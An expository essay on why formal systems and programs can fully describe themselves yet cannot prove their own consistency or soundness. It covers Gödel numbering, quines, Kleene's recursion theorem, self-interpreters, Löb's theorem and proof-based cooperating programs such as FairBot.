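# Self-Description and Self-Proof: Can a System Model Itself Without Being Able to Prove Itself Sound?

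## What it means to describe a system and to vouch for it

A formal system or computer program describes itself when it holds an exact representation of its own axioms, rules or code. It proves itself when it shows, by its own methods, that its results are free of contradiction or that they are true. Self-description is easy. In any ordinary programming language, one can write a program that prints its own source code exactly, and mathematical theories can describe themselves just as completely. But in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

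A theory can describe all of its own rules and still be unable to prove that they never lead to a contradiction. This can seem odd, because a theory that can describe its rules seems to have everything it needs to settle the question.

### Theories, consistency and soundness

A theory is a set of axioms together with fixed rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a list of formulas is a proof. A computer can therefore check a proof, even if finding it took ingenuity.

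The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke for "the next number" (so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), and signs for addition and multiplication. Seven axioms govern these symbols. Zero is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, every number except zero is a successor, and the other four give the usual step-by-step rules for adding and multiplying. These seven alone make up a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction, which has one axiom for each formula φ:

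[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′))] → ∀x φ(x)

If φ holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then φ holds for every number. There is one such axiom for each formula φ, so there are infinitely many, but they all share a pattern that a computer can recognise.

A theory is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is enough to rule out 0 = 1, because in classical logic a theory that proves some sentence and its negation proves every sentence. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false. But a consistent theory need not be sound, as a toy theory shows.

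Adding to Q the axiom that some number is its own successor gives a toy theory that is consistent but proves a falsehood, since no natural number is its own successor. To show that the theory is consistent, we can add to the natural numbers one extra object, ∞, whose successor is ∞. Any sum involving ∞ is ∞, and so is any product, except that zero times ∞ is zero. nLab's *Robinson arithmetic*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, gives this structure as the simplest non-standard model of Q, meaning the simplest structure other than the natural numbers in which all seven axioms hold. The added axiom also holds there, because ∞ is its own successor. Anything proved from axioms that hold in a structure also holds in that structure. Since 0 = 1 is false in this one, the toy theory cannot prove it.

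For each number one can write down, the toy theory proves that the number is not its own successor. It also proves that some number is its own successor. These theorems don't contradict each other, because none of the theory's axioms rules out numbers beyond those with numerals. PA can prove by induction that no number is its own successor, since zero is not, and if x is not, then x′ is not either. But PA has a similar limitation, which can be described after explaining how a theory of numbers can have theorems about proofs.

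### Turning formulas into numbers

PA has no symbols for formulas or proofs. Coding fills the gap by assigning a number to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sets out a scheme close to Gödel's own, in which every symbol first gets a number: 0 gets 1, the successor stroke gets 2, the equals sign gets 5, and so on through the alphabet. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack a sequence into one number, raise the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, … in turn to the powers in the sequence and multiply:

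2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430

So 2430 is the code of 0 = 0. The false formula 0 = 1, which PA writes as 0 = 0′, becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070. Decoding works because every number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. For instance, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the expression 0′.

A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method can encode it, with the codes of the formulas as the exponents. The numbers grow very fast (a list with the single line 0 = 0 gets the code 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits), but their size is no obstacle to a theory that covers all numbers. Any coding scheme works as long as a machine can translate between formulas and numbers in both directions.

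### Provability, Con(T) and reflection

Because a machine can check proofs, the relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a computable relation between numbers. PA, and even Q, has a formula Prf(x, y) that captures this relation, meaning that the theory proves Prf(n, m) if the number n codes a proof of the formula with code m, and proves the negation of Prf(n, m) otherwise.

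Putting an existential quantifier in front of this formula gives the provability predicate of a theory T, ∃x Prf(x, y). For a sentence P, the shorthand □P means "there is a proof of P in T", which is slightly misleading because □P contains the code of P rather than P itself. Provability is also harder to check than a given proof. If T proves P, it also proves □P, since the proof can be exhibited within T. If T does not prove P, there is in general no finite check that would show this, because a search through all possible proofs never ends.

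Two statements about a whole theory can now take the form of arithmetic. Con(T) is the single sentence ¬□(0 = 1): no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. With the coding above, Con(PA) is the sentence that no number x stands in the relation Prf to 119,070. The reflection principle is the theory's nearest approach to a statement of its own soundness. It is the scheme

□P → P

with one instance for every sentence P: if P is provable, then P. It has to be a scheme because of a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, by which no formula of arithmetic can pick out the codes of the true sentences. The plain statement "everything provable is true" therefore has no translation into PA's language as one sentence. Reflection yields consistency at once. Put 0 = 1 for P, and the instance reads "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1"; since 0 = 1 is refutable, it is not provable.

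The PA version of the toy theory assumes only Con(PA). Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, was asked whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence, and offered PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If this theory were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, the theory is too, and it proves the false sentence that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Yet for each number one can write down, it also proves that this number does not code such a proof. For a reader who doubts that PA is consistent, Solovay pointed out that Q can replace PA in the example.

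### A ladder from description to proof

Between printing one's own code and proving one's own soundness lie several intermediate feats. In rising order, a system might do the following.

1. State its own axioms and rules. PA has a formula that holds of exactly the codes of PA's axioms, and another for the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B. It proves, for example, that the code of "x + 0 = x for every x" is the code of an axiom.
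2. Run or simulate its own code. An interpreter for a programming language can run a copy of itself. In PA's case the relevant program is one that prints PA's theorems one after another. If that program prints a certain sentence at its thousandth step, PA proves that it does.
3. Confirm that one given proof is correct. If n codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, a finite calculation in PA establishes that it does.
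4. Exclude one given proof of 0 = 1. The number 18 decodes to the bare term 0′, which is no proof of anything, and PA proves that 18 does not code a proof of 0 = 1. It proves the same of every other particular number.
5. Prove Con(T), the one sentence that covers all numbers together.
6. Prove the reflection principle, in every instance.

Nobody disputes that PA can do everything up to ruling out any particular number as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. It can also prove a limited form of its own soundness, since for any particular number t and sentence P, PA proves "if t codes a proof of P, then P". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, traces this principle to a suggestion of Gödel's from 1938 and to a proof by Artemov and Strassen in 1992. If t codes a proof of P, then PA proves P and therefore the conditional. If t does not, then PA proves that it does not, and the conditional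 again follows. This argument does not extend to the reflection principle, which assumes only that some proof exists and so gives no specific t to check.

As with the toy theory, excluding each proof separately does not give PA a proof of Con(PA). PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for n = 0, n = 1, and so on, but a proof is finite and cannot list infinitely many cases. PA would need one general argument, and if it is consistent it has none. The result is not specific to PA. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved it in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. They showed that a consistent theory T in the language of arithmetic cannot prove Con(T) if a suitably simple formula can pick out its axioms and T is at least as strong as IΣ₁. IΣ₁ is a fragment of PA with induction only for formulas that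 say, roughly, that a number with some checkable property exists.

The limit on reflection is stricter. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that a theory of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. PA proves the instance for 0 = 0, which adds nothing, but cannot prove the instance for 0 = 1, which would be informative. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom is not enough to prove reflection for PA. If PA plus Con(PA) could prove it, the theory could use the instance for the negation of Con(PA) to conclude that PA does not refute Con(PA). That is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), which the enlarged theory cannot prove either.

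These theorems are not in doubt, but it is disputed whether Con(PA) is the right way to say that PA is consistent. Gödel's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, shows that one particular sentence is unprovable, and the wording of that sentence matters. J. Barkley Rosser devised a provability predicate that counts a proof of P only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-P. If PA is consistent, Rosser's predicate picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet PA can prove the "consistency" statement built from it. Hardly anyone accepts this as a real self-proof, and Artemov calls such formulas contrived. But Artemov thinks Con(PA) is also unfaithful, in the opposite direction, because its "every x" covers the extra objects in non-standard structures, like ∞, and none of those codes an actual proof. On this view, the ladder's fourth item, taken as a whole series,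 already states what consistency means.

The limit restricts what PA can prove, not what mathematicians can prove about PA by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀, a principle that PA itself cannot prove. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure a doubter anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T). The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* makes this point and identifies the real loss as David Hilbert's hope of using a weak and uncontroversial theory to prove strong theories consistent, such as the set theory in which most of mathematics can be done. If a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory whose theorems it includes cannot prove the strong theory's consistency either. One can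 add the missing consistency sentence as an axiom, but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency sentence, and the process repeats.

Some philosophers conclude that an idealised machine can know its own code or know that everything it knows is true, but not both. Some researchers think the limit on self-proof is also an obstacle for any agent that wants a proof that the successor it builds will reason correctly. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, holds that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if consistency is stated case by case. Other logicians avoid the limit by changing the theory or the notion of proof. Still others hold that self-trust doesn't need a proof, either because a reasoner simply adopts it or because it is a matter of probability.

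## How a system can hold a complete description of itself

A finite system can hold a complete description of itself, but not by containing a full copy of itself. Suppose a surveyor paints a complete map of a town on the floor of the town square. The map has to show the square with the map on it, which has to show a smaller map, and so on without end. A program that stored its whole source code as a piece of text would face the same regress. The stored text would be part of the source code, so it would have to contain both itself and the rest of the program, which no finite text can do.

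The regress stops if the program stores only part of its text and computes the rest. To do this, it uses the stored part twice, once as instructions and once as data.

### One text used twice

The method works even in English:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the quoted words plainly, then again in quotation marks, and ends up with the line above. The quotation contains only the first half of the line, but the instruction to repeat the words in quotation marks reproduces the second half.

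Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A quine may not read its own file from the disk, which would be cheating. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text under the name s. This text is a template for the whole program. It consists of "s = ", a gap marked %r, a line break (\n) and the second line with its % doubled. In the second line, s % s puts s into its own gap, and print outputs the result. The mark %r makes Python insert the text in quotation marks, with the line break still written as \n, and the doubled %% comes out as a single %. So the program prints "s = " followed by the template in quotation marks, which is its first line, and then print(s % s), which is its second.

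Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. Replace the printing instruction in both places by one that prints a length:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program assembles its own source code, counts the characters and prints 50, which is correct if the line break counts as one character. It could just as easily search its code for a certain instruction or send the code to another computer.

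### Von Neumann's tape

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same method to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of such machines, describes three components. A building unit reads an encoded description from a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes. A copying unit makes a second copy of any tape, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If M is the three units together and Φ(M) is a tape that describes M, then M, when given Φ(M), builds another M and makes a second copy of Φ(M).

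1. The building unit decodes the tape and builds a new M.
2. The copying unit duplicates the tape without decoding it.
3. The control unit gives the duplicate to the new M and starts it.

The result is a second M with its own copy of Φ(M). The tape describes M but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copying unit can duplicate a tape without a description of it. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* conclude more generally that the machine must both copy and translate the description, since a description cannot describe itself.

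The method requires a constructor that can build a copy of itself. Von Neumann worked out his machine in detail as a pattern in a grid of cells. According to Pesavento in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, a universal constructor in this grid reads the description of any inactive pattern, builds it in a blank area and then sends it a starting signal. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the researcher Barry McMullin pointed out that "universal" has no fixed meaning for constructors, though it does for computers, so one has to show in each case that the constructor can build itself. In McMullin's view, von Neumann passed over this point by considering only machines that start out inactive.

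### Kleene's theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the method works for every computable use a program might make of its own text. He did so in the last two lines of a section of a short note, where, as Moschovakis remarks in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the result appeared "unbilled". Write run(e, x) for the output of program e on input x. For every computable function g of two inputs, there is a program z such that, for all x,

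run(z, x) = g(z, x)

A programmer can write "my own source code" as if it were an ordinary instruction, and some program will carry it out. The result is a quine if g(z, x) is z, and a program like the one that printed 50 if g(z, x) is the length of z.

A machine that holds a complete description of itself can be built without having that description in advance, though Yanofsky notes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that one would seem to need it. Moschovakis gives a two-line proof, which uses an operation S that builds a value into a program. If t is a program with two inputs, S(t, y) is the program that results from fixing the first input at y, so run(S(t, y), x) = run(t, y, x). A computer can do this by adding a line at the top of t that sets the first input to y.

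1. Write a program e₀ that takes inputs t and x and computes g(S(t, t), x). Nothing about z is needed here, since e₀ has to work for any t.
2. Build e₀ into itself, and call the result z. That is, z = S(e₀, e₀).
3. Then run(z, x) = run(e₀, e₀, x) = g(S(e₀, e₀), x) = g(z, x).

The theorem also has a form about transformations. For every computable transformation f from programs to programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Their texts may differ, but on every input they give the same output or both run forever. To derive this form, let g(z, x) be the output of f(z) on x. Computing g requires an interpreter, a program that can run any program from its text.

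Suppose f turns each program into one whose output is 1 higher. No number equals itself plus 1, so e can behave like f(e) only if it never produces an output. The theorem still holds because ordinary programming languages allow programs that run forever.

### The diagonal lemma

The same construction works for sentences. Write ⌜B⌝ for the code of a formula B. The diagonal lemma holds for Q, for PA and for any other theory that can represent the computable functions. For every formula E(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence C such that the theory proves

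C ↔ E(⌜C⌝)

C is a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property E. The construction needs an operation D that substitutes a formula's code into the formula itself, so that D(⌜B⌝) is the code of the sentence B(⌜B⌝). The steps match Kleene's one for one.

| Step | Programs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a text to itself | S(t, t) | D(⌜B⌝) |
| Add the intended use | e₀ computes g(S(t, t), x) | G(x) is E(D(x)) |
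| Apply the new text to itself | z = S(e₀, e₀) | C = G(⌜G⌝) |
| Result | run(z, x) = g(z, x) | C ↔ E(⌜C⌝) is provable |

The last row for sentences holds because C is E(D(⌜G⌝)), and D(⌜G⌝) is the code of G(⌜G⌝), which is the sentence C. The theory can do this calculation itself, so it proves the equivalence.

For example, let E(x) mean "x is even". The lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "the code of this sentence is even". In the prime-power coding, every code is even because the exponent of 2 is the first symbol's number, which is at least 1. The sentence is therefore true, and PA proves it. Whether self-reference produces paradox or unprovability depends on the property E.

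In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found a pattern common to these constructions and many others. Yanofsky restates it without Lawvere's category theory. The pattern can be shown in a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, such as the texts of programs. The entry in row t and column u is the result of applying u to t, so each diagonal entry is the result of applying a text to itself. Applying a rule α to every diagonal entry gives a new list of values. If that list is one of the table's columns, then the entry where that column crosses the diagonal equals the result of applying α to that same entry, so α leaves some value unchanged.

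In Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma, the changed diagonal is a column, so α leaves some value unchanged. The contrapositive establishes limits. If α changes every value, as when it swaps yes and no, then the changed diagonal cannot be a column, and the system lacks something one might have expected it to have.

### A program that defies its own prediction

Self-prediction is one of the things that a system can lack. Suppose P is a program that reads the text of any other program, always halts, and answers whether that program will print "yes". By Kleene's theorem, there is a program z that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and then does the opposite. If P predicts "yes", z prints "no", and otherwise z prints "yes". So P is wrong about z. The description is not to blame, since z has its complete and correct source code and P as well. Anyone who runs z and looks at the screen will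 get the right answer, but no prediction that z makes in this way and then reverses can be right. (A predictor that may answer at random can escape the contradiction, which is the idea behind reflective oracles.)

Rice's theorem generalises the argument to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property. If one could, a second program could use it to transform every program that has the property into one that lacks it, and vice versa. By Kleene's theorem, some program would behave exactly like its transformed version, so it would both have the property and lack it.

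A program can still predict its own behavior correctly in particular cases. It can predict that it will print "yes" and then print "yes", and a program with no loops or self-calls can include a correct argument that it will halt. The theorems rule out a method that is right about every program.

A program that tries to predict itself by simulating its entire run falls back into the regress of maps within maps. Suppose the program finishes after N steps, and simulating each step takes at least one step. The simulation then takes at least N steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so N would have to be at least N + 1. Such a program therefore never finishes. It starts a simulation, in which a copy starts another simulation, and so on. A faster computer doesn't help, because the simulated run still has the same number of steps. A program can simulate its own first thousand steps,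 but it will have taken more than a thousand steps by the time it has the result.

*The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2026) gives a minimum size for evaluators in a small language of true-or-false expressions. An evaluator in this language is an expression that takes an input and the code of another expression, and gives that expression's value on the input. Rosko proved, with the proof checker Rocq, that an evaluator correct for all expressions of up to n bits must itself have at least (n − 4)(n + 2) bits. For expressions of up to 100 bits, the minimum is 9,792 bits. Every evaluator in the language also gives the wrong value for at least one expression, which is built from the evaluator by the diagonal construction. A larger evaluator can evaluate that expression correctly, but the same construction then produces another expression that the larger evaluator gets wrong.

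### Languages in which every program halts

In some programming languages, every program halts. This makes them useful for writing proofs, because a program that runs forever could pass as a proof of anything. In many of these languages, a program can still obtain its own text, since Kleene's equation run(z, x) = g(z, x) needs only the operation S, not an interpreter. But a classical argument seems to show that they cannot have a self-interpreter, an interpreter written in the language it interprets.

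Suppose a language in which every program halts could express its own interpreter u, so that u(k, x) gives the output of the program with code k on input x. Then d(x) = u(x, x) + 1 is also a program in the language. Let k be the code of d. Then d(k) = u(k, k) + 1 = d(k) + 1, which is impossible for a number. Since d(k) has to halt, there is no such u. In an ordinary language, d(k) would run forever and no contradiction would follow.

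A second reason for doubt came from Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee, who concluded in 1991 that the language System F probably could not represent its own programs in a typed way. They could represent System F in a richer language, F-omega, but F-omega seemed to need a richer language again. Brown and Palsberg's *Self-Representation in Girard's System U* showed that this regress is not infinite, because System U, a still richer language, can represent itself. But System U has programs that never halt, so the classical argument did not apply to it.

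Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built a self-interpreter for F-omega, where every program halts, even though the classical argument seems to rule one out. They avoided the assumption that all programs have codes of one common type. F-omega assigns each program a type, which determines what inputs it accepts, and rejects any combination in which the types don't fit. The classical argument uses plain numbers as codes, so a program that accepts numbers can always accept its own code. In Brown and Palsberg's scheme, the code of a program of type τ has type Exp τ, which varies with τ. Érdi (2015), in slides on *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, points out that d applied to its own code may not be well typed, even if the interpreter, d and the code of d all are. If it isn't, that combination isn't a program and the contradiction doesn't arise.

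Verkleij shows in *A study in meta*, using the same steps as Kleene's proof, that if all codes share one type, a self-interpreter gives every function from a type to itself a value that the function leaves unchanged. A language in which every program halts cannot have such a self-interpreter, because not every function in it has such a value.

Although one impossibility proof had failed, Brown and Palsberg still had to construct an interpreter. They required a code to be data, with no computation left to do, and different programs to have different codes. A program cannot serve as its own code because it may contain a function applied to an input, which is a computation still to be done. In their simplest scheme, they put a marker m in front of each applied function. The program "f applied to a" becomes "given m, apply m(f) to a". Nothing can run until m is specified. The interpreter sets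 m to the function that returns its input unchanged, so m(f) becomes f, restoring the original program. Their full scheme also allows other operations on the same code, such as measuring a program's size.

Whether this counts as an interpreter depends on the definition. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) showed that Brown and Palsberg's conditions admit a near-trivial interpreter for almost any language of this kind that has numbers and pairs. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition, acknowledged that Brown and Palsberg's own interpreter has structure that his lacks, and asked for a better definition.

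The word "interpreting" covers two tasks, which is part of the difficulty. One recovers a program from its code, and the other works on the code itself and produces the code of the result. In Érdi's example, the first turns the quoted text "3 + 5" into 3 + 5, which the language can then evaluate, and the second turns it into "8". Brown and Palsberg's 2016 interpreter does the first. Interpreters in everyday use are closer to the second, and they also check types, since they receive programs as strings of characters that may contain errors. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, modelled this in F-omega by giving all codes one type and requiring the interpreter to return a special value for badly typed programs. If the language can also join the code of a program to the code of its input, the classical contradiction comes back. Ding and Zhang stress that their result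 is compatible with Brown and Palsberg's because the two concern different definitions.

### What the description leaves open

A self-interpreter for a language in which every program halts can look like a self-proof. Logicians often treat types as propositions and programs as proofs of them. For every τ, the interpreter turns anything of type Exp τ into something of type τ, which resembles the reflection principle, "if τ is provable, then τ". In a comment on Bauer's post, Dan Doel noted that it looks like a statement of consistency and suspected that the typed codes keep Gödel's theorem from applying. There is no conflict in the simplest scheme, because Exp τ there amounts to "if a certain trivial truth holds, then τ". This is equivalent to τ, so the interpreter establishes only "if τ, then τ". In PA's reflection principle for a sentence P, the assumption is that some number codes a proof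 of P, which is not just P in another form.

A system that has its own complete code can answer any question that a bounded inspection would settle, such as how long the code is or what happens in the first thousand steps. It can sometimes also prove facts about its whole run, but having the code does not give it a method for answering every question about that run. For example, the statement that the program printing PA's theorems will never print 0 = 1 concerns infinitely many steps and is equivalent to Con(PA).

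An exact self-description doesn't make a system's results true. The toy theory built on Q can describe its own axioms as precisely as Q can, but it still proves false statements about numbers. Even if a machine has access to its own code, some further reason is needed to think that what it proves is true.

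## Why a complete description does not give a proof of consistency

PA can represent all of its own proofs and reason about how they combine. This ability is an obstacle to proving its own consistency, because the proof of Gödel's second theorem relies on it. The theorem shows that if a theory describes its own proofs accurately in this way and proves itself consistent, then it also proves 0 = 1.

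### The derivability conditions

Three conditions state what a theory T has to establish about its own proofs. They apply to all sentences P and Q.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves P, then T proves □P | Whenever T has a proof of P, T can prove that there is one |
| D2 | T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | T proves that if "if P then Q" and P are both provable, so is Q |
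| D3 | T proves □P → □□P | T proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable |

According to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019), D1 and D2 go back to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, whose textbook contained the first detailed proof of Gödel's second theorem, and Löb added D3. Gödel had only sketched a proof in 1931, in a paper marked "Part I", and never published a second part.

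PA satisfies D1 because it can confirm any given proof by a finite calculation. For D2, joining a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q. PA can describe this operation on codes and prove that it always works.

D3 takes much more work to verify, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates about a dozen pages. Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) points out that D3 does not follow from D1, although the two look alike. To verify D1, we start with a particular proof and calculate with its code. Verifying D3 in effect means proving D1 for PA within PA itself, which takes a single argument that covers every number that might code a proof of P.

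The conditions require only that T correctly describe what it can prove. They do not require that what it proves be true, so they are conditions on self-description and not on self-trust.

They also don't define provability. As an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows, the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three conditions. The theorems below therefore hold for this formula too, but they then tell us only that a consistent theory cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not a sentence. To learn anything about proofs, we need a formula that picks out the theorems of T and also satisfies the conditions. (Rosser's predicate does the first but not the second, so the theorems below don't apply to it.)

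### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is about the reflection principle, "if P is provable, then P". It says:

> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose that C is true. Then its "if" clause is satisfied, so 0 = 1. We have shown that if C is true, then 0 = 1. This conditional is C itself, so C is true, and therefore 0 = 1.

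PA avoids the paradox because it has no formula for truth. It has one for provability, and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". In the paradox, C follows from "C is true" without any further assumption. The corresponding step from "P is provable" to P is an instance of reflection, and Löb's theorem assumes that T can prove this one instance.

Assume, then, that T proves □P → P. T also proves each of the following lines.

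| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 9 | □L → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | line 10 and D1 |
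| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 don't use the assumption, so they hold for every sentence P. If L had a proof, T could prove both "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable". Together these would give a proof of P, which is the conclusion in line 7.

The assumption at line 8 lets us replace "P is provable" with P, so line 9 is "if L is provable, then P." L is equivalent to this statement, so T proves L. By D1, T also proves that L is provable, and P follows from line 9.

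Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable" is itself provable. The answer isn't obvious, because H would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. But T proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Suppose T proves Con(T), the sentence that 0 = 1 is not provable in T. Then T also proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", since a conditional holds whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

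Gödel's own argument used a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable". This is a special case of L. When P is 0 = 1, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to "L is not provable". Line 7 then reads

□G → □(0 = 1)

or, turned round, Con(T) → ¬□G. In words, T proves that if T is consistent, then G is not provable. If T could also prove Con(T), it could conclude that G is not provable, which is equivalent to G. T would then have proved G, and by D1 it would prove that G is provable as well, which is a contradiction.

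The argument works because T can correctly derive what would follow from a proof of G, not because T's description of itself has a gap or mistake. Q, which lacks induction, can represent each of its proofs but, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes, cannot prove the step from Con(T) to ¬□G.

A theory can prove this result about itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives a version of Löb's theorem inside T, □(□P → P) → □P. When P is 0 = 1, this gives Con(T) → ¬□Con(T), so PA proves that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In 1976 Solovay showed that this version of Löb's theorem, together with D1, D2 and ordinary logic, yields every general law about provability in PA that can be written with □ and logical connectives.

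### What the theorems rule out

A consistent T can still prove "if P is provable, then P" for each of its own theorems, since the conditional follows from P by logic alone. It cannot prove the conditional for any other sentence.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If PA could prove the statement "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in PA, then it is true", it could also prove the conjecture itself. So for a conjecture that PA cannot settle, PA cannot prove in advance that any PA proof of it would be correct.

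The limit also applies to sentences that T can easily refute. In fact, a consistent T cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable:

1. Suppose T proves ¬□P.
2. Then T proves □P → P, because the first half is false.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
4. By D1, T proves □P, which contradicts ¬□P.

PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it cannot prove that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

If PA is sound, every instance of reflection for PA is still true. Löb's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove most of the useful ones. The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), finds this troubling. The usual response to Curry's paradox is to deny that "C is true" is always equivalent to C. There is no similar reason to deny reflection, since proving something is supposed to establish it. Priest therefore thinks that an adequate theory of arithmetic should prove every instance, and that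 the rules of inference used in Löb's proof should be given up.

A rule that is easy to confuse with reflection also holds for PA: if PA proves □P, then PA proves P. This is a fact about PA that follows from assuming PA is sound, since a proof of P must then exist. It doesn't give PA a proof of □P → P. The rule fails for Solovay's theory, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable but does not prove 0 = 1.

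The limit can also apply to theories whose axioms a computer cannot recognise. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026), in *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, discuss such theories, classifying sentences by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. Suppose a theory includes IΣ₁, and the formula that picks out its axioms begins with "there is" and has *n* alternations. If all the theory's theorems that begin with "for every" and have *n* alternations are true, then the theory cannot prove that they are. Giving a theory a more complicated set of axioms therefore changes which kind of soundness it cannot prove.

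### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also show that a proof exists. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example from a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

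Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. If each cooperates only with exact copies of itself, two copies will cooperate, but a single extra space in one of them would make both defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the two programs' decisions seem to depend on each other. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The argument has four steps.

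1. Suppose PA has a proof of P. FairBot searches through all proofs, so it finds this one and cooperates. Then P is true.
2. The reasoning in step 1 uses only FairBot's code, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

PA proves this instance of reflection without any general guarantee that its proofs are correct. The instance holds because FairBot makes P true whenever it finds a proof of P.

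FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate too. So if what PA proves about the programs is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. But PA cannot prove this, because it would have to prove that there is no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. This is why PrudentBot, a stricter program from the same 2014 paper, uses PA plus Con(PA) to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot.

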